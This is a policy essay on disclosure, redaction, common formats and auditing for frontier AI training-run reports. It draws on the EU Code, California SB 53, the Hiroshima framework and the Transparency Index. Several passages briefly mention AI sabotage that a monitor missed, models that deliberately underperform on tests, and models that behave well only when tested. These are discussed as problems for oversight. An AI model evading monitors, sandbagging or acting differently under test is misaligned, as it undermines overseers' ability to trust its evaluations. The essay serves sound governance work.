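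None of this works once the weights are public, because neither the developer nor the Commission can access the copies on other people's machines. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked soon after Meta began sharing them with researchers, and takedown requests could not remove every copy. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what most users do with an old version or force them to install a safer one. It is unclear when monitoring under the Code should end if other companies still host the model after its developer has stopped.

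After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can still publish warnings, fix the copies it hosts and alert the companies it knows are using the model. But it can't count on correcting a bad release decision later, so the results of tests run without safeguards matter most in the model's report.

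## What to publish, what to give only to trusted recipients and what to withhold

A complete set of reports on the example run would reveal when its weights first became worth stealing, what the company's monitor misses and roughly how much the model cost to train. Nobody should expect a developer to publish all of that. A developer can justify withholding information because it would help competitors or attackers, but not because it would embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit. Developers often treat these as a single reason for secrecy.

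### Telling the reasons apart

A developer can test a claim of commercial value by asking what a competitor would do differently after reading the item, such as copy a method, save money or move a launch date. If the competitor could already work the item out from the company's prices or a day of using the model, there is no secret to protect. Passing this test isn't always enough, because the Seoul commitments allow companies to keep commercial information from the public only if the harm of disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. In the example run, the share of biological data might interest a competitor slightly, but it matters a great deal to a biosecurity team.

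If a company claims that disclosing an item would be dangerous, it should name the harmful act that the item would make easier, such as stealing the weights, getting round a filter or building a weapon. "It could be misused" is too vague. The danger isn't always obvious, though. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that the methods testers use to draw out a dangerous ability can also help someone misuse the model. Even a test result alone could point an attacker towards research that had not looked promising.

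The easiest way to tell whether a company is withholding a result out of embarrassment is to ask whether it would have published a better one. In July the example company's monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage. If it had caught all 50, the company would probably have published the figure. This test can mislead, though, because a bad result may also expose a real weakness. If the four missed acts had something in common, a malicious employee could copy it to evade the monitor. In that case, the company should publish the score but withhold the description of the four acts until it has fixed the monitor.

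Legal exposure is harder to judge, because even a company that has done nothing wrong can spend years in court. A developer can reasonably leave its lawyers' advice out of a report, but it should include the facts that the advice was about. If fear of lawsuits justified withholding those facts, the companies that had done the most wrong would have the strongest justification for secrecy.

The redaction clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets much the same limit on what developers may withhold. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but the clause doesn't list reputation or liability as grounds for redaction.

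### Who decides

Under California's SB 53, the developer makes the initial decision about what to redact. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require it to send that text to anyone, and no official approves the redactions in advance. The attorney general could sue over an improper redaction, but would first need some reason to suspect it.

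The EU Code handles this better because the regulator, the AI Office, still sees awkward results that a company can hide from the public. The office receives the whole model report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The developer then publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, leaving out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

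The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has the most developed procedure for outright disagreements. It covers cases where a developer facing a fine wants to see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the documents but can't share them with the developer that hired them. They can ask for wider access. If the company that supplied a document objects, the Commission decides on what terms to disclose it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the developer's need for the document in its defence.

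Training run reports could use a similar rule. The company would give the regulator the full text, mark the passages it wants to keep from the public and state what kind of harm it fears from publishing them. The regulator would decide within perhaps 30 days, after consulting a cybersecurity or biosecurity agency if the company claims that publication would be dangerous. The company could appeal to a court, and the passages would stay secret in the meantime because publication is irreversible. Outsiders should also be able to appeal decisions to withhold, because a regulator that ignored a warning has its own reasons to keep that warning secret.

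### Matching each item to its readers

The table applies these tests to the main items in the reports.

| Item | What a competitor or attacker could learn | Who needs it | Least revealing form that still serves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | When to launch first; when the weights are worth stealing | Evaluators, cybersecurity agencies; later, schools and other public services | Exact dates for evaluators and agencies; the expected quarter for the public |
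| Compute | Cost and likely capability | Regulators; independent forecasters | Two significant figures for regulators; a range for the public |
| Parameters | What the model costs to run, and so the profit margin | Regulators checking the compute; businesses building on the model | Exact active and total numbers for regulators; a range for businesses |
| Data sources | Which data is worth buying or copying | Biosecurity specialists; businesses; copyright owners | Kinds of source for the public; amounts of dangerous data for specialists |
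| Loss | Whether a new training method works | Regulators comparing the run with its forecast | Full curve for regulators; gap from the forecast for the public, after release |
| Dangerous-capability results | Whether the model is worth stealing, and for what | Government specialists, evaluators, customers | Score, threshold and type of task for the public; tasks and methods for specialists |
| Safeguards | How to get round them | Evaluators, regulators, customers | Kinds of safeguard and test scores for the public; the mechanism and unfixed flaws for evaluators and regulators |
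| Cluster location | Where to spy or sabotage | The national government | Exact site for the government; country for the public |
| Internal use | How far research is automated; which employees to target | Regulators; other developers, for incidents; the public | Kinds of task, share of work reviewed and incidents for the public; access details for regulators |

The top two rows are the most contentious. Kolt and colleagues would give information about current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Belfield sees a large public benefit in publishing dates and compute, but also a risk that competitors would change their plans to beat a published date. He does not say which matters more. Most of the disagreement goes away if the public gets less precise figures. A school system preparing for a more capable model can plan around "the fourth quarter of 2027" almost as well as around 1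 October, and a competitor would gain much less from it.

Companies can disclose their security measures the same way. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether its security meets its own commitments, and tell the government its RAND security level and the details. This leaves the public relying on the company's assessment of its own security, so the government should be free to contradict that assessment.

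Other developers need little information. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an incident report that describes the dangerous use but omits the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. After the break-in at the hospital supplier, competitors would need to know how the customer got past the example model's safeguards so that they could test their own, but they wouldn't need to know how the company trained the model.

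The EU already uses different levels of precision for different readers. The European Commission's documentation form, part of the Code's transparency chapter, would give these results for the example run if the model had 8 trillion total parameters.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8.0 trillion | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
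| Length of pre-training | 100 days; 10 million chip-days | 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion, to two significant figures | 50 trillion, to one significant figure | Nothing |
| Kinds of data source | Listed | Listed | Listed |

The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose when it requests the information in its column, and it may request only what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The public doesn't receive the form, but the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which may include some of the same information. The Code also encourages them to consider publishing more. The form is a good model for precision but a poor one for timing, because an overseer that must explain why it needs a figure before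 receiving it won't get early warning.

### Who can be trusted

Kolt and colleagues want a government office that receives a report to be able to protect secrets, understand what it reads and act on it, and to be independent enough to act impartially. Few offices are good at all of this, so Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different parts of a report to different agencies. Biosecurity specialists, for example, would see the biological results but wouldn't need to see the network diagrams.

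*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a US government coordinator that would receive evidence of capabilities useful for both attack and defence, and pass the important reports to agencies that can prepare. For the example run, the coordinator might send the cyber forecast of 15% to 55% to the agency that protects power grids, without the parameters or the list of data sources. The coordinator would also be an attractive target for spies, so it should delete information it no longer needs.

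Sharing with other countries needs more caution. Thurnherr considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should give their foreign counterparts, based on whether an item is sensitive or proprietary and whether a leak could advance capabilities or harm security. By default, the institutes can safely share evaluation standards but not test results from before a model's release, although a close ally might receive those. After release, they should decide case by case whether to share the results, because a leak would reveal less about a company's plans.

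### Ways to reveal less

Ranges are the simplest technique, but a reader can combine them to estimate a figure that was withheld. Suppose the example company publishes its pre-training compute as 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its data as 40 to 60 trillion tokens, but keeps the number of parameters secret. Dividing the compute by six times the tokens gives between 560 billion and 1.7 trillion active parameters. The true figure is 1 trillion, so the two ranges reveal most of what the company meant to keep secret. Whoever chooses the ranges has to check them together, and should also make sure that none straddles a legal threshold.

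A company can instead compare a model with its predecessor. The example company could say that it used ten times as much pre-training compute as last time, but anyone with a decent estimate for the old model, which used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could then estimate the new amount. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures for the compute a company devotes to internal AI work, so that overseers can follow the trend without learning the budget. For example, the company could set the first quarter at 100 and report the next as 150. A regulator can't apply a threshold to such an index, so it needs the actual numbers as well.

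Delaying publication works well for information that is sensitive only for a time. The company could publish the dates from its February report on release day, 242 days after filing it, when competitors can no longer use them to launch first. But competitors may still want to copy a valuable data source by then, and a recipe for a weapon remains dangerous. A delayed report also doesn't help anyone who needed time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues would therefore tell auditors and regulators early which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public a little later.

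Governments can also publish totals. Suppose five companies file their plans, and the government announces that together they expect to use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training in the first half of 2027. The public learns how fast the industry is growing. But the example company can subtract its own 3 × 10²⁶ and learn that its four competitors average 2.25 × 10²⁶ each. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure. Removing names from incident reports has a similar weakness. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may be able to identify the developer from the tests described.

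A good redaction leaves a visible gap and explains it. The July report on internal use might contain this:

> The monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage. [60 words removed for cybersecurity: what the four missed acts had in common. We will publish them when we have fixed the monitor, by 30 September.]

A malicious employee can learn from this that there is a pattern to look for. If that reveals too much, the company can give a vaguer explanation, as SB 53 permits. Readers can't judge from either explanation whether the company needed to remove the words, so someone outside the company has to read the full version, as METR did with the passages Anthropic withheld from its risk report.

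When material is too sensitive to send anywhere, the regulator's specialists can visit the company, read it there and leave with only their notes. In the example, two of them might spend three days in July going through the 570 changes to the training code that no person had reviewed. This leaves no outside copy to leak, but the visitors will remember what they read and may later work for a competitor. The European Commission addresses this risk by requiring outside experts who read its case files to report any job with a company in the same market for three years after the investigation. Inspections can also reveal what the inspectors suspect, because the company can record what they look at. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can require the developer to switch off such logging.

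A developer can commit to a text without showing it by publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second document that gives the same one. The example company could publish the hash of its pre-training report on 1 February. When it publishes the report in October, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed its forecast since February.

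If the company hashed only the forecast, which is three whole-number percentages in order of size, anyone with a laptop could discover it almost instantly by trying all of the roughly 177,000 possibilities. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, then revealing the number along with the text. If it hashes each row of the report separately, with a new random number each time, it can later reveal one row and keep the others secret.

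A hash still shows that a report exists and when the company committed to it, but not that the report is true. A company could also publish hashes of several forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate one. The regulator should therefore hold the full text from the start and allow one hash per report.

### Trade secrets, public records and competition law

Information generally counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information ends that protection, but giving it to a regulator in confidence normally doesn't. Trade-secret law is therefore a much better argument against publishing information than against reporting it confidentially to a regulator.

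A company that argues against publication has to be specific about the harm it expects. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued shortly before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries by the time LawAI, a legal research group, wrote about the case, which made it harder to believe that any summary would ruin a developer.

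On 5 March a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that, to win on its property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and the court found its argument too abstract. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* cautions that the judge ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed. If the ruling holds, a developer that objects to publishing part of a training run report will probably have to identify the secret and explain what it is worth, much as the commercial test above requires.

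A report that a company files in confidence might reach a competitor through a public-records request. SB 53 prevents this by exempting incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use risk assessments. The state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents without the companies' names.

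An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use risk assessments, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The change protects real secrets, but it also hides everything else in the summaries. For example, a monitor's poor score would stay confidential even after the company had fixed the monitor. Confidentiality has some merit, since Charnock and colleagues expect companies to be more open with reviewers when reviews are confidential. A better compromise would keep the full summary confidential but also require a short public version.

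The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, which could cover parts of these reports if Congress ever required them. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep the documentation they receive confidential and protect it against cyberattacks.

Competition law limits what companies can tell one another. Authorities worry when competitors privately share costs or launch dates, because sharing them helps the companies coordinate. Belfield argues that publishing such information, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise this concern. That is probably right for most reports, but rivals can also use public announcements to signal to each other, which is another reason to publish a quarter rather than an exact date. When developers need to exchange security information, Belfield suggests sharing only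 what is necessary or sending it through a third party or the government.

It would be riskier for companies to use the reports to agree on when to train or release models. Competitors that promise each other to hold back a product have a problem under competition law, even if their motive is safety. A government that wants developers to slow down together should set the rule itself or explicitly permit them by law to agree on one.

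### The developers' case

Developers' strongest objection to sharing reports with governments is that governments leak. Every additional recipient increases the risk, and the EU's model reports can contain information useful to industrial spies, including new architectures and scaling laws that suggest better ways to train. Thurnherr adds that a safety institute that shares too much may lose companies' cooperation, at least where no law compels them to report. She documents no leak from an AI safety institute, but governments have lost very sensitive files before. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people.

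A regulator can protect against leaks better by collecting less than by promising to be careful. It can check whether a run matches its plan without the weights, the source code or the details of a new architecture, and specialists can inspect those at the company if they ever need to. The regulator should also have to meet a security standard before it receives anything, and tell the company promptly about any breach. Some risk would remain, but developers already tolerate a similar one, since their employees know most of what is in the reports and sometimes leave for competitors.

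Developers also fear that describing their training data will invite lawsuits. Belfield mentions the allegation that some of them keep quiet because the details would reveal copyrighted material they had scraped. The risk of being sued is a poor reason for secrecy, but it does justify limiting these reports to information about safety. Someone assessing a model's danger needs to know that, say, 0.3% of its data is biological sequences, but doesn't need to know which novels it was trained on. If the reports have to include the titles, companies will fight the whole reporting requirement to avoid disclosing them. Lawmakers who want to help novelists can do so in a separate law, as California did with AB 2013.

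The last worry is that disclosure could make companies race. Charnock and colleagues raised this about internal use, and it applies to planned runs too. The figures most likely to provoke a response should therefore be published late or as totals. But secrecy can also make companies race, because a developer that knows nothing about its competitors may assume they are further ahead than they are. OpenAI chose to publish its loss figures despite the competitive disadvantage, so at least one leading company thinks some openness is worth it. I would still keep confidential what share of its computing each company uses for automated research. A regulator needs that number every quarter, while the public could follow the trend from an industry total published six months later.

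## A common format for all developers

Without a common format, a regulator could have every developer's full, unredacted reports and still be unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous. One company might report its cyber score from before reinforcement learning and another from after. One might include the compute used to generate synthetic data in its total, while another leaves it out. Comparing their reports would then mislead a reader even if both were honest.

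### What the format has to fix

Even a word like "release" needs a definition. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has one field for the date a model first came out anywhere and another for the date it reached the EU market. "Internal use" is harder to define, because one company might date it from when any employee can open the model and another from when the model starts writing training code.

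Every number should have a unit and the stage of development at which it was measured. The example model completed 8% of simulated attacks in April, 31% at the end of June and 44% when finished. If another developer reports only "35%", readers can't tell which of those figures to compare it with.

Some fields have to be mandatory, or companies will fill in only the flattering ones. But if every field were mandatory, the format couldn't include measurements that only some developers know how to make. It makes sense to require a short list of fields from everyone and leave the rest optional.

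An empty field can mean that the question doesn't apply, that the developer hasn't measured the value yet, that somebody else has the information, or that the developer won't say. The format should make the developer state which. The EU form does this well for energy. A developer that can't estimate its energy use because its computing supplier hasn't provided the data enters "N/A" and describes what is missing.

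Finally, each report needs a version number, a date and a list of changed values with the old ones next to them. The share of biological data in the example run rose from 0.2% to 0.3% in April. If the company had overwritten the first figure, a biosecurity team opening the file in May would not have known about the increase.

### Comparing the loss of two models

Every developer measures loss, and OpenAI has proposed it as a shared metric. But developers report it per token, and each splits text into tokens in its own way, so their figures are not directly comparable.

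Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of one eighth. Another splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", and gives each piece a probability of one half. Both models give the whole word the same probability, because ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Yet the first has a loss per token of ln 8, or 2.08, and the second has a loss per token of ln 2, or 0.69.

The solution is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokens. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each ordinary English letter, and both companies will count the same number of bytes in the same file. The conversion is:

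bits per byte = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 turns the loss into bits. "Unbelievable" has 12 letters and costs both models 3 bits, so both score 0.25.

Now suppose the example company and a rival test their finished base models on the same 900 million bytes of text.

| | Example company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 200 million | 250 million |
| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.6 |
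| Loss per token | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Bits per token | 1.95 | 1.73 |
| Bits per byte | 0.433 | 0.481 |

The rival's model has an 11% lower loss per token but needs 11% more bits to encode the same text, so comparing the published losses would rank the two models in the wrong order.

For scale, a model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8 bits per byte, as leon2k2k2k explains in *Parameter Golf*, an account of a contest that OpenAI ran for small models. The contest ranked entries by bits per byte on a shared set of web text, so OpenAI has already used this fairer measure for other people's models. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents an existing tool that runs two models on the same documents, each splitting the text in its own way, and assigns their losses to the bytes.

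### What the conversion can't fix

Bits per byte are comparable only on the same text, and the choice of text can change which model scores best. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 domains, because a single figure for mixed text hides how well a model predicts each kind. For example, a model could predict web pages better than other models do but chemistry papers worse.

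OpenAI's published figures come from its own codebase, which no other company can use. Even if OpenAI shared it, comparing other developers' models with OpenAI's might be unfair. AI models now write much of the code at leading developers, and a model may predict code more accurately when its predecessors wrote it.

A public test text has the opposite problem, contamination. Copies end up in training data, and a model can then reproduce passages from memory instead of predicting them. If the rival's model had memorised a tenth of the shared text perfectly, its score would fall from 0.481 to 0.433 and the two models would appear equal. Memorising even 1% could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

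An outside evaluator could keep the text secret, or use only documents written after both companies had collected their data. But secret text is hard to reuse, because the evaluator normally has to run it on the developer's machines. New documents favor the model with more recent training data.

Model size is another complication, because a larger model usually predicts text better but needs more computation to run. Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a measure that relates a model's ability to compress text to the computation it needs. This is useful to a customer, but an overseer worried about danger should probably keep the two numbers separate, since someone who steals the model and has enough chips won't care about efficiency.

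Dangerous-capability scores are even harder to compare. A common format can't make different companies' private tests equivalent, and there is no formula for converting scores from one test to another. If the example company and its rival both report 44% on their own simulated attacks, the only way to compare the models is to run both on the same attacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists what else has to match, including the prompting techniques and the stage of development. Testers also have to check that neither model's training data contained the test, and that a low score doesn't come from refusals or deliberate underperformance. A common format can require companies to report all of this.

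### The EU form

The EU form is the most precise existing candidate for a common format, with recommended lengths such as 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) lets signatories use another layout if they document the same information.

Some of the precision is misleading. On the form, developers report the energy used in training to two significant figures, which for the example run's pre-training would be 3.4 × 10⁵ megawatt-hours. They also report how much computation the model uses to answer questions, but they choose the task and the hardware, so two companies could report identical figures for quite different work. Each developer describes its own methods for measuring compute and energy until the Commission sets them, which it could do through a delegated act, a kind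 of secondary law.

The larger problem is that the form has no fields for loss, dangerous-capability scores, safeguards or internal use, and it describes a model as it reaches the market. The Code's separate safety report covers most of the missing subjects, but nobody has written a comparable form for it.

### The Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima reporting framework, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs it. The framework's questions are more about companies than models. The first version, launched in February 2025, has 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

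The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the full questionnaire. One question asks how the organisation tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which is close to what a checkpoint report covers. But no question asks for a particular model's compute, test scores or training dates.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 submissions to the framework, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one was mainly about a model. Few gave error rates or test results, and most didn't clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned to do.

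Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework came out on 28 May 2026, with different questions for model developers, application developers and businesses that use AI. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that the new version keeps the seven sections but combines multiple choice with written answers. That should make submissions easier to compare. The OECD's (2026) list of organisations that pledged to use it includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. A questionnaire that suits all three organisations is unlikely to ask for the results of simulated network attacks.

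The new version is also quick to complete. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that it takes three to four hours, whereas a good report before training might take five people two months. The OECD checks that organisations have answered every question and that their links work, but doesn't assess whether the answers are true.

### Industry guidance and standards bodies

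The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are much closer to the subject. They explain how and when to test for dangerous capabilities, and they suggest measuring how well a model predicts scientific text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become useful. But they are guidance and have no fields for developers to complete. The Forum also holds that any method that rigorously links evidence to a safety conclusion "may be equally valid", which leaves each company free to report in its own way.

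ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but a company could meet it without disclosing anything about a particular training run. As of 2026, no standards body seems to have drafted a standard for reports on one model at successive stages. The closest existing model is STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which a common format could adopt for its test results.

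### What companies leave blank

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, provides the best evidence of how developers respond to a fixed list of questions. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for another six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

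The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The scores are for flagship models from around May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so they predate the EU's duties and California's law. The table lists some of the items companies most often left out, with two easy ones for contrast.

| Item | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
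|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| Enough detail to repeat the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Enough detail to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Change log | 13 |
| Terms of use | 13 |

The zero in the top row is the most serious for anyone comparing models, because without the overlap a reader can't tell how much of a score comes from contamination. Only IBM and Writer disclosed their compute, and neither was training the largest models. According to Wan and colleagues, the models thought to have used the most compute came from the companies that said least about it.

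IBM's score is good evidence that such disclosure is commercially possible, though IBM mainly sells to businesses that ask for these details, and its rivals at the frontier may have more to lose by disclosing them. Participation is also falling. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

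Outsiders have also tried to impose a common layout on model cards that were already published. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 of them, from nine developers, into trading cards so that readers can compare the models and see gaps in the reporting. Reformatting cannot supply measurements that the developers never published.

### A one-page template

The template below has a fixed core that every report repeats, so readers can follow each value across the page. Here are some of its lines for four of the example run's reports.

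| Core field | 1 February: plan | 20 April: checkpoint | 14 July: internal use | 1 October: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version measured | None yet | 20 April checkpoint | 30 June checkpoint | Final model, 31 July |
| Pre-training compute, FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁶ (planned) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning compute, FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁵ (planned) | 0 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
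| Biological sequences, share of tokens | 0.2% (planned) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Bits per byte on the shared text, base model | 0.437 (forecast) | 0.444 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Simulated attacks completed, standard tools, one attempt | 30% (forecast) | 8% | 31% | 44% |
| Highest score with any tools and up to five attempts | Not yet measured; due 31 July | Not yet measured; due 31 July | Not yet measured; due 31 July | 64% |
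| Overlap of training data with the tests | Not yet measured; due 17 March | 0.1% of test items | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The full core would also include the company and run names, the parent models, the active and total parameters, each capability threshold, the uncertainty range for each score and forecast, the changes since the last report, and the name of the person signing.

The two rows on attacks show why the settings belong in the label. A reader who saw 31% in July and 64% in October might think that the model's ability had doubled. With the same tools and one attempt in both months, the score rose from 31% to 44%. The company also failed to decide in February how many attempts its forecast and threshold allowed, which these labels would have required.

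Each report then adds a short part for its own stage.

| Stage | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| Before training | Start and end dates; compute ceiling; results of small runs; test plan; evaluators booked |
| Checkpoint | Forecast for this checkpoint; unexpected behaviour; pauses; decision to continue |
| Internal use | Tasks; longest unsupervised run; share of changes people reviewed; monitor's catch rate; incidents |
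| Release | Scores with safeguards on; outside evaluators' dates and access; who approved release |
| After release | What changed; which tests the company repeated; incidents |
| Retirement | Remaining copies; continuing internal use; models built from this one |

Every field accepts either a value or one of four reasons for a blank: not applicable, not yet measured (with a due date), held by someone else (with their name), or withheld from the public (with the harm the company fears). The page ends with free text, with up to 300 words on why the company thinks it is safe to continue and up to 100 on the best argument against. The company can also attach a full safety case.

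### Fixed fields or free argument

People who prefer free-form reports rightly object that a template directs attention to the risks its designers worried about, so a company can fill in every field and still ignore a danger specific to its model. In a free-form report such as a safety case, the developer can give the most space to the main risk. If that risk is that the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, the developer can spend 30 pages on it and one on chemistry.

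Templates also go out of date quickly. When Wan and colleagues revised the Transparency Index for 2025, they kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. They had good reasons, including the spread of AI agents and the points companies had been earning for empty statements, such as that a language model can generate text. But the revision made scores harder to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and part of that drop must come from harder questions, though some of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and neither in 2025.

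The Hiroshima submissions are the best evidence against relying on free text. Bogen and colleagues found that developers under intense public scrutiny could have given the most detailed answers, but sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own published documents. They blame the questions as well as the companies, since many questions amount to "Does your organisation do X?" and a company can answer with a general yes. They recommend mixing structured and open questions and providing examples of good answers. However, participants in an earlier University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to compare the reports by scoring or ranking them.

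The two sides are partly arguing about different material. Compute, dates and test scores can go into fixed fields without losing anything, but the reasons for believing that a model is safe cannot, so the template has both fixed fields and free text. Box-ticking is easiest where the answer is a yes or a choice from a list, so the core of the template requires numbers wherever possible.

Fields will become outdated, so each one in the stage parts should expire after two years unless someone argues for keeping it. The core should change rarely. When a new measure replaces an old one, developers should report both for a year. If the Transparency Index had scored companies on both sets of indicators in 2025, readers would know how much of the 17-point fall came from changes in what companies disclosed rather than changes in the indicators.

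### Who could own the standard

The European Commission is in the strongest position to set a common format. It already has a form, it can fix measurement methods by delegated act, and its rules apply to every large developer that sells in Europe. It would have to add fields for the stages before release, where its legal powers are weaker.

The OECD has wider political backing, because the G7 includes the United States and Japan, but that backing may not extend to anything compulsory. Linford (2026), in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, reports that in September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US "totally rejects" global AI rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for them. A voluntary format could survive that objection, but frontier developers would be a small minority of the organisations using it.

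The Frontier Model Forum could probably write a usable draft of the format fastest, since its members run the tests. But those developers would be deciding what they themselves have to disclose, and the Forum doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developers. An international standards body would have more legitimacy, but its standards typically take about three years to develop, which is longer than most frontier models stay in use.

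The most practical arrangement is for the Commission to own the core and for a small panel of evaluators, regulators and developers, with developers in the minority, to revise the stage parts every year. California, New York and Illinois could then accept the same document, because they already ask for nearly the same information. The shared test text should belong to an organization that doesn't train frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could replace the text regularly and run the test on each developer's model itself.

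## Checking that reports are true, complete and on time

A company could fill in every field of a common template and still mislead its readers. The table lists the main ways a report on the example run could go wrong, with the best check for each.

| Problem | Example | Best check | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Declares 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶ | Power and chip records; employees | Strong for compute, weaker for most other things |
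| Selective results | Gives the cyber score of 44 and leaves out the 64 | Test logs, compared with the plan filed in February | Strong if there is a plan |
| Vague wording | "Cyber risk remains acceptable" | Required numbers, and a regulator who can send the report back | Fairly strong |
| Late filing | July's internal-use report arrives in September | A calendar of due dates | Strong once the regulator knows about the run |
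| Honest error | Staff search the wrong set of logs | Outsiders repeat the work from the raw records | Moderate |
| Model behaves differently when tested | Careful in tests, reckless in real work | Logs of real use | Weak |

### Chips, power and saved copies

Training compute is the easiest figure to check from outside the company. A regulator can catch careless errors by comparing the company's declared inputs with one another. It can also get independent evidence from the electricity supplier, which knows how much power the site drew, and the chip seller, which knows how many chips it delivered.

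Even an exact count of chips gives only a range for the compute used, because utilisation varies. If utilisation were between 30% and 45%, the example run's pre-training would have taken 2.6 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could understate the real figure by a tenth without being caught.

Power bills don't show what the chips were doing, though, and half the chips might have been answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that developers regularly save copies of a model and keep a record of the training between them. An inspector could then repeat a few short stretches of training and check whether each one leads from one saved copy to the next. Repeating a thousandth of the example run's pre-training would occupy the whole cluster for 2.4 hours and cost about $480,000. The idea is promising, but researchers have tried methods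 like this only on models far smaller than frontier ones.

### Auditing the records

Many other entries are counts, which an auditor can check by sampling. In July the example company reported that its experts had read 930 changes to the training code. An auditor could pick 30 of those changes at random and ask for the experts' comments on them. If the experts had skipped a tenth of the 930, the auditor would have a 96% chance of picking at least one skipped change.

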